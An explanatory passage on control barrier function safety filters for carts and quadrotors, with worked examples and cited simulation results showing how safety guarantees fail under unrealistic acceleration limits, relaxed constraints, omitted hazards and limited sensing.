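The problem is worse if the proof ignored the real limits from the start. Suppose an engineer proves the certificate h = 10 − p − v²/20 on the assumption that a cart can brake at 10 metres per second squared, but the real cart can brake at only 2. At position 9 and speed 4, h is 0.2, so the cart counts as safe. The condition requires braking at 9.5 or more, so the filter has no admissible action, and it is already too late to stop the cart safely.

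In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) varied the acceleration limit of a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around three obstacles. The safety theorem assumes that the filter always finds a solution. If it finds none, the program applies the ordinary controller's action, capped at the acceleration limit.

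| Acceleration limit | Moments without an admissible action | Smallest clearance | Average distance from planned path (RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 352 | −1.415 m | 0.397 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m | 0.826 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0 | 0.001 m | 0.747 m |

The clearance figure has 0.7 metres subtracted for the quadrotor's radius and a safety margin, so a clearance of −1.415 metres means its centre passed about 0.7 metres inside an obstacle. This flight also had the lowest tracking error, but the planned path itself ran too close to the obstacles, so choosing a controller by tracking error alone would have selected the one that crashed.

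A filter can always return an action if it is allowed to relax the safety condition. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) does this when the original problem has no solution, and penalises the size of the violation. The filter of Vamsi and colleagues also relaxes only the safety condition, and it found a solution at all 74,590 steps of its racing tests. This result shows that the car could carry out every command, but not that every command satisfied the original safety condition.

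To keep the guarantee, the engineer has to include the real limits in the formula before proving it, as Vertovec and colleagues do. This makes the certified set smaller, and the limits have to remain true as batteries run down and parts wear out. A separate proof for each obstacle isn't enough either, because avoiding one may require turning left while avoiding another requires turning right. The engineer has to prove that a single action can satisfy all the conditions at once.

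### When the unsafe set leaves out a hazard

Suppose a person is standing at position 8 on the cart's track. The formula for h does not include the person, so at position 7.5 and speed 2, h is still 1.5 and the cart counts as safe. But the cart needs a metre to stop, so it will hit the person. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the cart never passes position 10. A verifier cannot find the omission, because the formula is its only description of what is dangerous.

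A safety filter can also start accounting for a hazard too late. Rahmadiansah's theorem assumes that the filter includes every relevant obstacle and that each obstacle's position and size are known. To save computation, the program includes an obstacle only once the quadrotor is within 3.5 metres of the required clearance. At that distance, the safety condition permits an approach speed of up to about 4.6 metres per second. A quadrotor approaching at 6 metres per second would already be violating the condition when the program first included the obstacle. This never happened in the simulations, which contained only known, stationary obstacles.

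Other hazards involve quantities that the state does not include. Rahmadiansah's model describes horizontal motion at a fixed altitude, so its certificate cannot account for the danger of sinking to the ground.

A larger safety margin around known obstacles does not protect against unknown ones. Many robots therefore build the unsafe set from sensor data as they move, but the guarantee then depends on what the sensors detect. The small quadcopter in the *ORN-CBF* experiments had four laser distance sensors and updated its map ten times a second. Such a map omits any obstacle that no beam has hit. The designer can treat all unobserved space as unsafe, but the robot must then travel slowly enough to stop within the space it has observed.
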